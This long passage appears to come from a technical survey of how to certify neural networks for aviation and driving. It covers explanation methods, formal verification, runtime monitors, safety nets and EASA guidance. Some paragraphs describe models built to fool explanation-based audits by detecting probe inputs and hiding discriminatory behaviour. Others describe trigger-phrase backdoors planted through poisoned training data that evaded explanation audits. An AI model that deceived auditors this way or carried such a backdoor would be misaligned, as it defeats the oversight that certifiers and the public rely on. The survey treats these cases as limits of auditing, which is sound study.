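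Insertion tests check the scores more directly. The tester starts with a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and measures how quickly the network recovers its answer. One drawback for certification is that a half-restored image is unlike anything in the ODD, so the test partly measures how the network handles unfamiliar images. Another is that a ranking can do well on the test and still omit something important. For example, if sensor *a* is switched on first, the original alarm goes off at once, so the Shapley ranking does as well as possible, but it does not show that *b* and *c* can replace *a*.

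### Disagreement and deception

The explanation methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients often contradict one another, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). The paper reports that 84% of the practitioners in one study had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that they had no standard way to resolve the conflicts. It also cites a comparison of eight attribution methods in which the ranking changed markedly with the type of network, the data and the evaluation method.

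Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, since they may measure different things. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that people should treat disagreement as a source of insight into the model. That is good advice for a developer, but it is harder for a certifier to follow because an applicant could try several methods and submit the explanation maps that look best. At a minimum, the applicant should have to name the method before seeing its results.

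Explanations may also differ between networks that give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions diverge between different types of model even when their predictions match. If every runway in the data has dry grass beside it, one network can rely on the markings and another on the grass with equal success. The attributions for both networks may be faithful even though they differ. An explanation is therefore evidence about the particular network it was generated from, and developers must repeat the analysis after retraining.

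A more serious problem is that people can build a model to produce innocent explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated in its decisions about real people but detected the artificial inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations described the harmless rule. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that this worked against both methods in tests on income and on the risk of reoffending, with little loss of accuracy.

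Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, replicated the experiment on reoffending and then tried combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the bias much better. But the problem is not limited to these two methods. The 2026 review also describes a proof that such deception remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

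*Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) recounts a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. An engineer looking for faults in a network is in a cooperative setting. A manufacturer seeking approval has an interest in the result, even if it is honest. Certifiers have an advantage over the public because they can demand the program and its weights. They could find a separate detector in the code fairly easily, but one hidden in the weights would be much harder to spot.

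### Concepts and rules

A bright patch on a saliency map does not show whether the network responded to the shape, colour or texture of what is there. Concept-based methods try to describe the network in words people use. To test for the concept "painted markings", engineers collect pictures with and without markings, record one layer's outputs for each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about markings. The engineers can then shift the layer's outputs in the direction the probe associates with markings and measure the effect on the network's answer.

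This could support a claim that the network distinguishes runway markings from taxiway markings, which is close to how a requirement would be worded. People usually go wrong by stopping after the probe. As with the neuron that responded to a car on the left, finding the information in one layer does not show whether or how later layers use it.

Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights, and a probe on the model's layers still predicts better than chance whether a review is positive. This is possible because random weights leave much of the input's information intact, and the probe itself learns to predict sentiment from it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which brain scans of a dead salmon appeared to show activity related to the emotions of people in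 photographs it was shown, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results as a finding. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. A certifier could reasonably require this control, since it takes little extra work.

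Surrogate rules describe the network's behaviour from outside. The Anchors method looks for a rule, such as "if both runway edges are visible, the answer is 'runway'", that holds for nearly all altered copies of an input, and reports how many copies the rule applies to. For the alarm, "if *a* is 1, it sounds" is always true, while "if *b* is 1, it sounds" is true for three of the four combinations of the other sensors.

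Such a rule is attractive as evidence because a reviewer can compare it with a requirement. But it is only as reliable as the sample used to derive it. If a rule fails for one disturbed copy in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 random copies will include no exception. LIME's linear formula has a similar weakness. When sensor *a* breaks, the formula for the alarm gives 0.5, halfway between silent and sounding, even though the alarm is certain to sound.

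*On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (Falconmore, 2022) examined rules from the explanation method Anchors for networks that classify text as positive or negative. Some rules looked sufficient in the sample, but other changes to the text could still reverse the network's answer. Falconmore had to add words to these rules before a verifier could prove that the words in them guaranteed the answer.

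### Explanations with a proof

The alarm has only eight input combinations, so you can find its minimal sufficient sets by hand. For a neural network, the explanation algorithm has to call a verifier. It then produces a robust explanation, which is a set of inputs that guarantees the network's answer as long as every other input changes by no more than a limit ε.

The basic algorithm starts with every input fixed, then frees each one in turn and calls the verifier. It leaves the input free if the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, and fixes it again if the verifier finds a change of answer.

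In the alarm example, suppose the algorithm releases *a* first. The alarm still sounds, so *a* stays free. Releasing either *b* or *c* as well could then silence the alarm, so both stay fixed and the explanation is {*b*, *c*}. If the algorithm tries *b* and *c* before *a*, the explanation is {*a*}. Each run gives one sufficient set, which depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the inputs. A certifier who received only {*a*} would have a proof that *a* is sufficient, but would not know that *b* and *c* together provide a backup.

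Each image needs many calls to the verifier, and some calls run out of time. The usual algorithm then keeps the unresolved input in the explanation, although that input may have no influence. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents an algorithm that lets unresolved inputs vary during later steps and lists them separately as unknown. In the paper's small example, a network classifies tumours from nine measurements. The usual algorithm returns measurements 6, 7 and 9, but includes two of them only because the verifier ran out of time. The new algorithm finds actual changes in the network's answer for measurements 6, 8 and 9, and leaves only 7 as unknown.

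Their algorithm, FaVeX, also saves time by testing inputs in batches, reusing the verifier's work from the previous call, and searching for a changed answer near the most promising point it has already found. The table gives average times per image on one graphics processor, with a limit of 60 seconds for each call to the verifier:

| Network and images | ReLU neurons | Usual definition | New definition | Pixels that can change the answer | Unknown pixels |
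|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, handwritten digits | about 25,000 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 160 | 94 |
| 3 layers, small colour photographs | about 25,000 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes | 210 | 252 |
| 7 layers, handwritten digits | about 230,000 | 4 hours | 74 minutes | 207 | 249 |
| 7 layers, small colour photographs | about 230,000 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 467 | 266 |

The larger network has 17 million parameters. This is a large advance, because earlier methods of this kind rarely handled networks with more than tens of neurons. Under the usual definition, none of these runs found a pixel that could change the answer.

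The averages come from only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one, and all the images are tiny. Explaining 200 pictures of runway approaches at 1.8 hours each would take 15 days, even if they were no harder than these images. The explanations are also long. For the larger network, they include 58% of a digit's 784 pixels. The pixels that can change the answer are more informative than the full set. In one example, they showed how the digit could become a different one.

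For a safety case, the most useful part may be the list of pixels that cannot change the answer. If the list included all the grass beside a runway, the applicant would have proof that the colour of the grass did not matter in that image, for changes of up to ε. In the experiments on the larger network and colour photographs, ε was 16 of 255 brightness steps, and the difference between dry and green grass can easily exceed that. The proof also holds whether or not the network's answer is right, so there can be a valid explanation for an answer that mistakes a taxiway for a runway.

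### Readable models and internal mechanisms

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a formula with five terms, need no separate explanation because a reviewer can read the actual calculation they perform for every input. An applicant can then claim that the component follows a stated rule throughout its ODD. Several certification experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to use such models wherever possible.

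A short list of tests on individual pixels cannot recognise a runway that moves around the picture, so a model that people can read in full is rarely possible for camera images. Designers can instead make part of a network readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network designed so that people can trace its decisions to patches of the picture. Its maps of these patches change substantially when the network's weights are randomised. The maps show which patches the network used, but not what it responded to within them.

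In another design, a neural network turns the picture into facts, and readable rules then process them. A reviewer can check the rule "do not land if there is a vehicle on the runway", but applying it still depends on the network to detect whether there is a vehicle.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how an ordinary trained network computes its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of neurons that together carry out a recognisable step, such as detecting a pair of converging lines. To test a suspected circuit, they run the network on one picture with a runway and one without, copy some neurons' outputs from one run into the other, and see whether the network's answer changes. A well-tested circuit would be the closest equivalent to tracing code to a requirement, because it would connect a named function to particular weights.

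Networks often have several routes to the same answer, as the alarm does. If an engineer disconnects *a*, *b* or *c* alone, the alarm keeps sounding, so someone who tested the sensors one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Disconnecting them in combinations shows how the alarm depends on them, but a large network has far too many combinations to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this redundancy overdetermination and cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Circuits also often fail to hold for new kinds of input.

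Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, break a layer's outputs into a larger number of features, each intended to have one clear meaning. A language model can then describe each feature, and researchers score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can be similar for trained networks and networks with random weights, so a high score does not show that the network learned the feature. Changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output gives better evidence, although backup routes in the network can hide that effect.

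### Certifying the explanation itself

A certifier might ask for limits on how unfaithful an explanation can be. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes a certificate with three conditions. The predictions must be reliable enough, a lower bound on the explanation's faithfulness must exceed a threshold, and an upper bound on its instability must stay below a limit. Instability here means how much the explanation changes when the input or the conditions change slightly.

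The bounds come from conformal prediction, which uses a held-out sample to set a limit. If developers measure the instability of explanations for 99 images and take the tenth-largest value as the limit, the instability of an explanation for a new image will exceed it with a probability of at most 10%. The method requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure, but the new image has to come from the same source as the 99. Like a failure rate from testing, the bound does not reliably apply to unfamiliar conditions.

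Their main argument for such certificates is a theorem with a simple construction. Take two models that are identical except for how they treat one extra input, which is always 0 in the certification data. One model ignores it and the other gives it a large weight. Their predictions on those data are identical, so no measure of accuracy or confidence on the data can distinguish them. In a numerical check where the extra input became active in use, one model's accuracy was 0.82 and the other's was 0.41. Reading the weights beforehand would have revealed the difference between the models.

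The theorem is correct and is a good reason to look beyond test scores, but it does not show that explanations are the only remedy. A verifier that let the extra input vary between 0 and 1 would also expose the difference, as would a test with that input switched on.

The experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. In one, an attacker planted a rare phrase in the training data of a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. The attacker could then make the model misjudge 88% of chosen messages, while its validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89. The explanation shifted, and Shakhovska and colleagues present this as the only measured sign of the attack. But their instability score rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, below the study's limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have kept its certificate.

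In another experiment, the researchers planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data. Once a fifth of the examples in one class contained the phrase, the trigger worked 99% of the time. An audit of explanations for ordinary inputs missed the trigger because the phrase did not occur in those inputs. The researchers report this as a limit of the approach.

Another problem is that the experiments treat an explanation as faithful if it stays close to a reference explanation from the same model under normal conditions. A runway network that had always relied on grass would score perfectly as long as it continued to do so. The certificate can detect a change in how a model decides, which would be useful after retraining or compression, but someone still has to establish that the original way of deciding was acceptable.

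### What certification experts expect

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people with expertise in AI, explanation methods and certification about what these methods could contribute. The participants came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the researchers found most of them through their own networks. A sample like this cannot show how common an opinion is, but the interviews record what people had learned from using the methods.

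Explanations were mostly successful in development, where they helped the practitioners find errors and biases, check that a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand their data. Projects failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations, experts had no time to study them, or nobody knew enough to check an unexpected correlation. Many of the practitioners chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, even though they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability.

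Some of the experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds already exist or because no explanation of a complex application could be complete and robust enough. The others thought that anything that prevents harmful defects belongs in certification, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. In a later summary, *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that explanation methods cannot comprehensively answer whether a model is safe to use.

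Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. This is a problem for explanations because a saliency map, unlike a test report, may describe something that never happened, even if the manufacturer is honest. Either manufacturers must guarantee their explanations, which they can hardly do with present methods, or certifiers must learn to examine how each explanation was produced.

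### Whether these methods explain at all

One expert with a background in neuroscience doubted that the methods explain anything. People often decide by intuition and justify the decision afterwards, and the expert thought explanation methods similarly provide a justification. In the expert's view, the only real explanation of a network's output is the complete calculation.

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, makes the same objection at length. Landgrebe defines an explanation as an exact or almost exact causal account of how a system produces its output, such as Maxwell's equations give for electromagnetic fields. An interpretation is a description that gives people a subjective sense of meaning, as a sermon does for a biblical text. Landgrebe argues that the millions of interacting terms in a neural network rule out an explanation, so the field has quietly redefined the word to mean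 interpretation. For example, some methods label individual neurons with terms such as "water", choosing the label whose position in the pictures best overlaps with the neuron's activity, but the labelled neurons contribute only a little to the network's output.

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to neural networks and finds that all four fit. In one account, an explanation is a valid deduction from laws and facts. A network's output can be deduced from its weights, its input and the rules of arithmetic, and the number of steps doesn't affect whether the deduction is valid. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. The paper defines interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

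This answers Landgrebe's claim that networks are inexplicable in principle, but it does not help a certifier much, because nobody can review a million steps. The account of interpretation is more useful. People can check whether a short explanation derived from the full calculation preserves what matters, so its value need not be subjective. A verified explanation passes that check for the property it states.

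One of Landgrebe's own examples also suggests that heatmaps can provide more than subjective meaning. Heatmaps revealed that a network recognised horses by notes printed on the pictures. When researchers put the notes on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. The heatmaps had led to a controlled experiment that tested a cause. Landgrebe accepts that interpretations can help people understand a network's limitations, which is close to what the interviewed experts reported.

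Landgrebe proposes instead that engineers specify, compose and test AI systems as they do other machines, and end each chain of components with a logical one whose results they can check. In his example, a chatbot for an electricity company translates a customer's sentence into logic, a theorem prover determines whether it is a request to cancel a contract, and a person handles any sentence the system cannot translate. The guarantee holds only if the translation is correct. For a runway network, turning pixels into facts is the whole task, so the proposal does not solve the hardest part. A peer reviewer also thought the paper a little ungenerous to industry, which already tests its networks extensively.

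### What each family adds to the argument

The case for explanations as certification evidence needs them to link behaviour to intent, to be faithful, and to hold throughout the ODD. The families contribute to these three premises very unevenly:

| Family | Link between behaviour and intent | Faithfulness | Coverage of the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Suggests which inputs to investigate | Uncertain; the available tests can expose a bad method but cannot validate a good one | One input at a time |
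| Concepts | Uses the vocabulary of requirements | Needs proof that the network uses the concept, and a comparison with random weights | The example pictures |
| Surrogate rules | Gives a rule to compare with the requirement | Approximate, with exceptions that sampling can miss | The neighbourhood of one input |
| Formal explanations | Proves which inputs can be ignored | Exact, apart from rounding and verifier errors | Small changes to one image, or whole ranges if there are few inputs |
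| Models readable by design | Direct, for the readable part | Exact, for the readable part | Complete for the readable part, if its own inputs are correct |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Could connect weights to functions | Experiments can support it, but rival accounts may fit equally well | Unproven; circuits often fail on new kinds of input |

No row supplies all three for a network that takes camera images as input. Formal explanations and readable models come closest when a component has a few inputs with physical meanings, such as distance and speed. But engineers can usually write down the requirement for such a component and use a verifier to prove directly that the component meets it, so these components need explanations least.

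## Certifying the system around the network: monitors and backups

Proofs and explanations do not provide enough evidence to certify camera-based neural networks at the highest assurance levels. Designers can rely less on the network by adding a simpler component, certified by ordinary methods, that checks, limits or replaces the network's output.

*GURU* (2026) traces runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In this pattern, an unverified, high-performance component runs the system. When the system nears the edge of its safe range, a decision module hands control to a verified fallback. Engineers have since applied the pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

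### How far the assurance level can drop

If a network performs a Level A function alone, it must meet the whole Level A requirement. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in current practice for ordinary software, a complex function can instead meet Level C if it is protected by a monitor and a backup that meet Level A.

The network must still reach Level C, and designers can take the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the function's level because another aircraft system would catch its errors, they cannot lower it again by adding a monitor inside the function. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could prevent network failures from disabling the monitor, but they doubt whether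 anyone can yet show that the network has the required assurance or that the monitor detects all of the network's failures.

EASA is even more cautious. Its 2024 guidance initially rules out Level A and B items inside an "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the network, and does not allow levels to be reduced within it. The monitor and backup that justify a lower level must therefore be outside the constituent. EASA accepts them to compensate for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

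### Limiting the output

The simplest of these designs is an output limiter, such as the 5-degree cap on steering commands. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies a more elaborate limiter to the ACAS Xu networks. It corrects any output that would break a stated safety rule, so all 45 networks are certain to obey their stated rules, but it does not enforce rules that nobody has stated.

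Fenn and colleagues describe a limiter for networks that draw boxes around objects. It enlarges each box enough to be sure of covering the object, given how well the network's boxes overlapped the objects' true boxes during development. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose the network places a pedestrian between pixels 0 and 10, and its overlap is never worse than two-thirds. The pedestrian can then extend no further right than pixel 15, since 10/15 is two-thirds, and by symmetry no further left than −5. Doubling the box about its centre, so that it runs from −5 to 15, therefore guarantees that it covers the pedestrian. The guarantee fails if the overlap is worse in service than it was in development. It also fails if the network misses the pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

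### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead reject the network's answer when something looks wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a runway-finding network:

- An ODD monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude fit a normal approach. It would reject the aircraft one mile out at 900 feet, because it checks the angle of descent as well as the distance.
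- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training images.
- A model monitor records the values in the network's last layer when it answers correctly in training, and rejects answers whose values fall outside those ranges.

They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The last column follows from their figures:

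| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted, share of all images | Correct answers rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors halve the number of undetected errors, but mostly because they reject 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced undetected errors to 12.0%. Answers that pass all three monitors are only slightly more reliable than unchecked answers.

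The unfamiliar-input monitor did better on deliberately degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every one. In the heaviest fog, it let few errors through but also rejected most of the images the network got right. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, it caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

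The difficulty behind these results is that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether a monitor should reject a new combination of features that appeared only separately in training, even if the network handles it well. Many of these monitors are themselves trained on data, as Fenn and colleagues point out, so a certifier would need the same evidence for the monitor that was missing for the network.

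### Switching to a backup controller

If a system rejects the network's answer, something else has to act. In a runtime assurance design, a monitor checks the network using inputs that engineers trust. When the monitor detects a problem, a switch passes control to a simple backup, which may only be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that this works in aviation, citing an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground.

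The monitor needs its own route to the sensor data. If it receives images that the network's software has already processed, a fault in that processing can corrupt the input to both the monitor and the network. Engineers would then have to develop the processing to Level A too.

The switch must also happen early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres, so the switch must start while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger et al., 2025) warns that a fail-safe may act too late when a system is already close to leaving its safe region. Designers can make the monitor warn sooner, but then more of its warnings will be false.

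### Correcting a network with a stored table

Where a complete reference exists, a stored table can correct the network's mistakes one by one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) applies this method to HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Both systems imitate parts of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The full logic is a table that would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

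They build a safety net as follows:

1. They train networks on every entry in the reference table. Memorising the examples is welcome here, because the networks will never have to answer for anything else.
2. They run the networks on every entry and compare the advice with the reference.
3. They store each entry that a network gets wrong, with the right advice, in a smaller correcting table.
4. In service, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry. If the correcting table contains that entry, the system uses the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's.

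| | HCAS (turning) | VCAS (climbing and descending) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the reference | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correcting table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The system needs one answer per second, and computing one takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on the workstation. The combined system matches the reference in every listed situation, however inaccurate the networks are, because a less accurate network only makes the correcting table larger. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for verification and generalisation without any statistical estimate.

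The method applies only when a trusted reference covers every input and there are few enough inputs to check them all. Its guarantee covers only the situations listed in the tables. Between entries, the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring entries, whereas the safety net rounds to one of them. An earlier safety net from 2021 used formal verification to cover the space between entries, but only for a small part of the ACAS Xu table.

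The saving in memory is less impressive than it looks, because the safety nets return only the recommended advice, and a plain list of that advice would be smaller. At one byte per situation, the list would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Compression matters more for the real systems. At a similar spacing, they estimate about 1.2 billion situations for each part of ACAS Xu, and they expect a production safety net to be considerably larger.

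In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) replace each table with a diagram of yes-or-no questions rather than a network, and store repeated parts only once. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables for turning shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with every piece of advice preserved. The researchers estimate that a network with a safety net would take 65 MB or more. The networks they tested matched the tables in only 57% to 70% of the situations that call for a manoeuvre, which explains why a correcting table can grow so large. The diagrams leave out the scores behind the advice, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

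Boniol and colleagues also checked the original tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had tried to prove for the networks, and found that four fail on at least one table. Either the properties or the tables need correcting, and a safety net that reproduces the tables exactly would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

A safety net also does not lower the network's assurance level. Fenn and colleagues explain that the network alone produces the output for most inputs, with no backup if it fails on them, so it inherits the full level of the function. The exhaustive comparison is strong evidence towards that level, but EASA's initial exclusion of Levels A and B would still apply.

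### How much a monitor reduces the failure rate

Suppose that a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and that its monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the misses are independent of the errors, the system fails at a rate of

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in 100,000 hours. The independence is doubtful when both components use the same camera, or when designers trained both on the same images. Suppose that low sun causes a tenth of the network's errors and also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11% of the errors, and the system fails once in about 9,200 hours. This is the common-cause problem that also affects redundant sensors.

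Showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% of errors is no easier than testing the whole system. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to see the monitor catch 300 errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours, as long as directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testers can save time by provoking errors, with artificial fog for example, but then they have to show that the monitor catches natural errors equally well.

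False alarms reduce safety as well as convenience. If the monitor raises one every 10 hours, the system will switch to its backup unnecessarily about 100 times for every real error. Suppose each unnecessary switch, such as an emergency stop in traffic, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. The false alarms then add 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, which doubles the failure rate in the first calculation. People may also start to ignore alarms if many of them are false.

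### Tasks without an easier check

Relying on monitors and backups requires a safe fallback and a check that is easier than the task. A car can usually stop, though not safely on a level crossing, and a system that stopped at every doubt would be useless. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) therefore rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution. An airliner cannot stop in the air. The proposed system for steering an aircraft along the runway after touchdown would have little to fall back on if the pilots were unconscious.

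The second need is harder to meet for perception. A collision-avoidance network's outputs can be compared with a table, but there is no equivalent for recognising pedestrians. A monitor that could detect every pedestrian the network missed would itself have to recognise pedestrians, and if engineers could certify that monitor to Level A, they could use it instead of the network.

A monitor can perform a simpler task than the network it checks. A radar or laser scanner can detect something solid within stopping distance without recognising it as a pedestrian. This gives useful but partial protection, although the scanner may also react to a harmless plastic bag. *TRIM* (2026) notes that sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production cars.

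A monitor can also check whether a network's outputs are physically plausible. In one test in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), glare made a network stop detecting a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised a warning, because nobody that close could have left the scene so suddenly. It caught over 93% of the failures in the tests. It gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% of scenarios.

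Tracking cannot help with a pedestrian the network never detected. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector has missed a person, but the monitor is also a learned component that must be certified. Even if the 93% detection rate held in service, a network that erred once in 1,000 hours would still cause an undetected failure about once in 14,000 hours. That would be a large improvement for a driver-assistance system, but aviation and railways require far lower failure rates for their most critical functions.

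## Readiness criteria in the new standards

An applicant can combine tests, proofs, explanations and monitors in many ways, and an authority has to decide which combination is enough. By December 2026, regulators and standards bodies had written several sets of criteria for learned components, though the main ones for aviation were still drafts.

### Mature technology and sufficient evidence

Engineers use "readiness" both for the maturity of a technology and for the strength of the evidence about a product. NASA grades maturity from 1 to 9. At level 1 scientists have observed the basic principle, at level 6 engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the system has worked on a real mission. In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a version for machine learning, with levels from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment). Their scale lets a project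 return to an earlier level, because faults that appear late often come from the data.

A high level on either scale is not enough for approval. Suppose a runway-finding network has flown on a test aircraft for a year, but its developers never wrote down its operational design domain (ODD) or recorded which images they trained it on. The technology would be fairly mature, but an authority would have almost nothing to assess.

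EUROCAE (2026) has started a working group on a "certification readiness level" scale, aimed at new low-carbon aircraft rather than neural networks. For learned components, EASA suggests that authorities discuss the route to approval only after they have a description of the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring after deployment. An applicant who can describe all six is ready for a first meeting, but may still be far from having enough evidence.

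### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA has developed its criteria in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, lists objectives and suggests ways to meet many of them. EASA warns that this issue is not yet definitive guidance, but certification projects already use the papers through special conditions, which an authority sets for a product when the general rules do not cover it.

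The papers classify applications by the role people play:

- Level 1 systems assist people.
- Level 2 systems cooperate with people and may act under their oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

These levels are different from assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A network that shows pilots where the runway is would be a Level 1 application, but its software could need assurance level C or A depending on what happens if the pilots believe a wrong answer.

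Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules). The comment period ended on 12 August.

Binding rules are following more slowly. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation,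 such as aerodromes.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to cover errors in the data and training. Developers must also show that the component performs as required, generalises and is robust.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through increasingly broad tests. Learning assurance puts another V in front of the implementation, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the version in ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard from the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee. For the runway network, it would work roughly like this:

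1. Engineers assess the hazards and give a function and an assurance level to the "machine learning constituent". This is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, which they treat as one unit.
2. They write the constituent's requirements, including its ODD and permitted errors, and check that these are correct and complete.
3. They collect and label images, check their quality, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
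4. They choose a design for the model and train it.
5. They verify the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against the requirements. The first V ends here.
6. They write the program that will run the model on the aircraft, following DO-178C for software or its counterpart DO-254 for hardware.
7. They check that the installed constituent performs as well as the trained one, and then return to ordinary system tests.

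The handover in the middle separates two kinds of mistake. Step 5 should reveal whether the trained network confuses taxiways with runways, and step 7 should reveal whether the onboard processor rounds the numbers badly. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that testers can judge the copy's fidelity only after integration, because a single software or hardware item may contain only part of the constituent.

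EASA's objectives follow the same sequence. Under DM-07 and DM-08, applicants define what good data means for their application and verify the data against that definition. LM-02 and LM-05 cover performance measures and tests on independent data. LM-03 requires applicants to identify the training tools, and to qualify them if they want credit for the training process itself. Because training tools are large and change often, most applicants will probably prefer to base their evidence on the frozen model instead. LM-06 covers the conversion from the trained model to the installed one. If applicants later change the processor, they must analyze which objectives the change affects.

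Objective LM-04 is the hardest to meet as written, because it requires quantified generalisation bounds. Theoretical bounds are too loose for large networks, so an applicant will usually have to rely on a fresh test set. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find concrete methods for objectives like this.

### A standard that keeps moving

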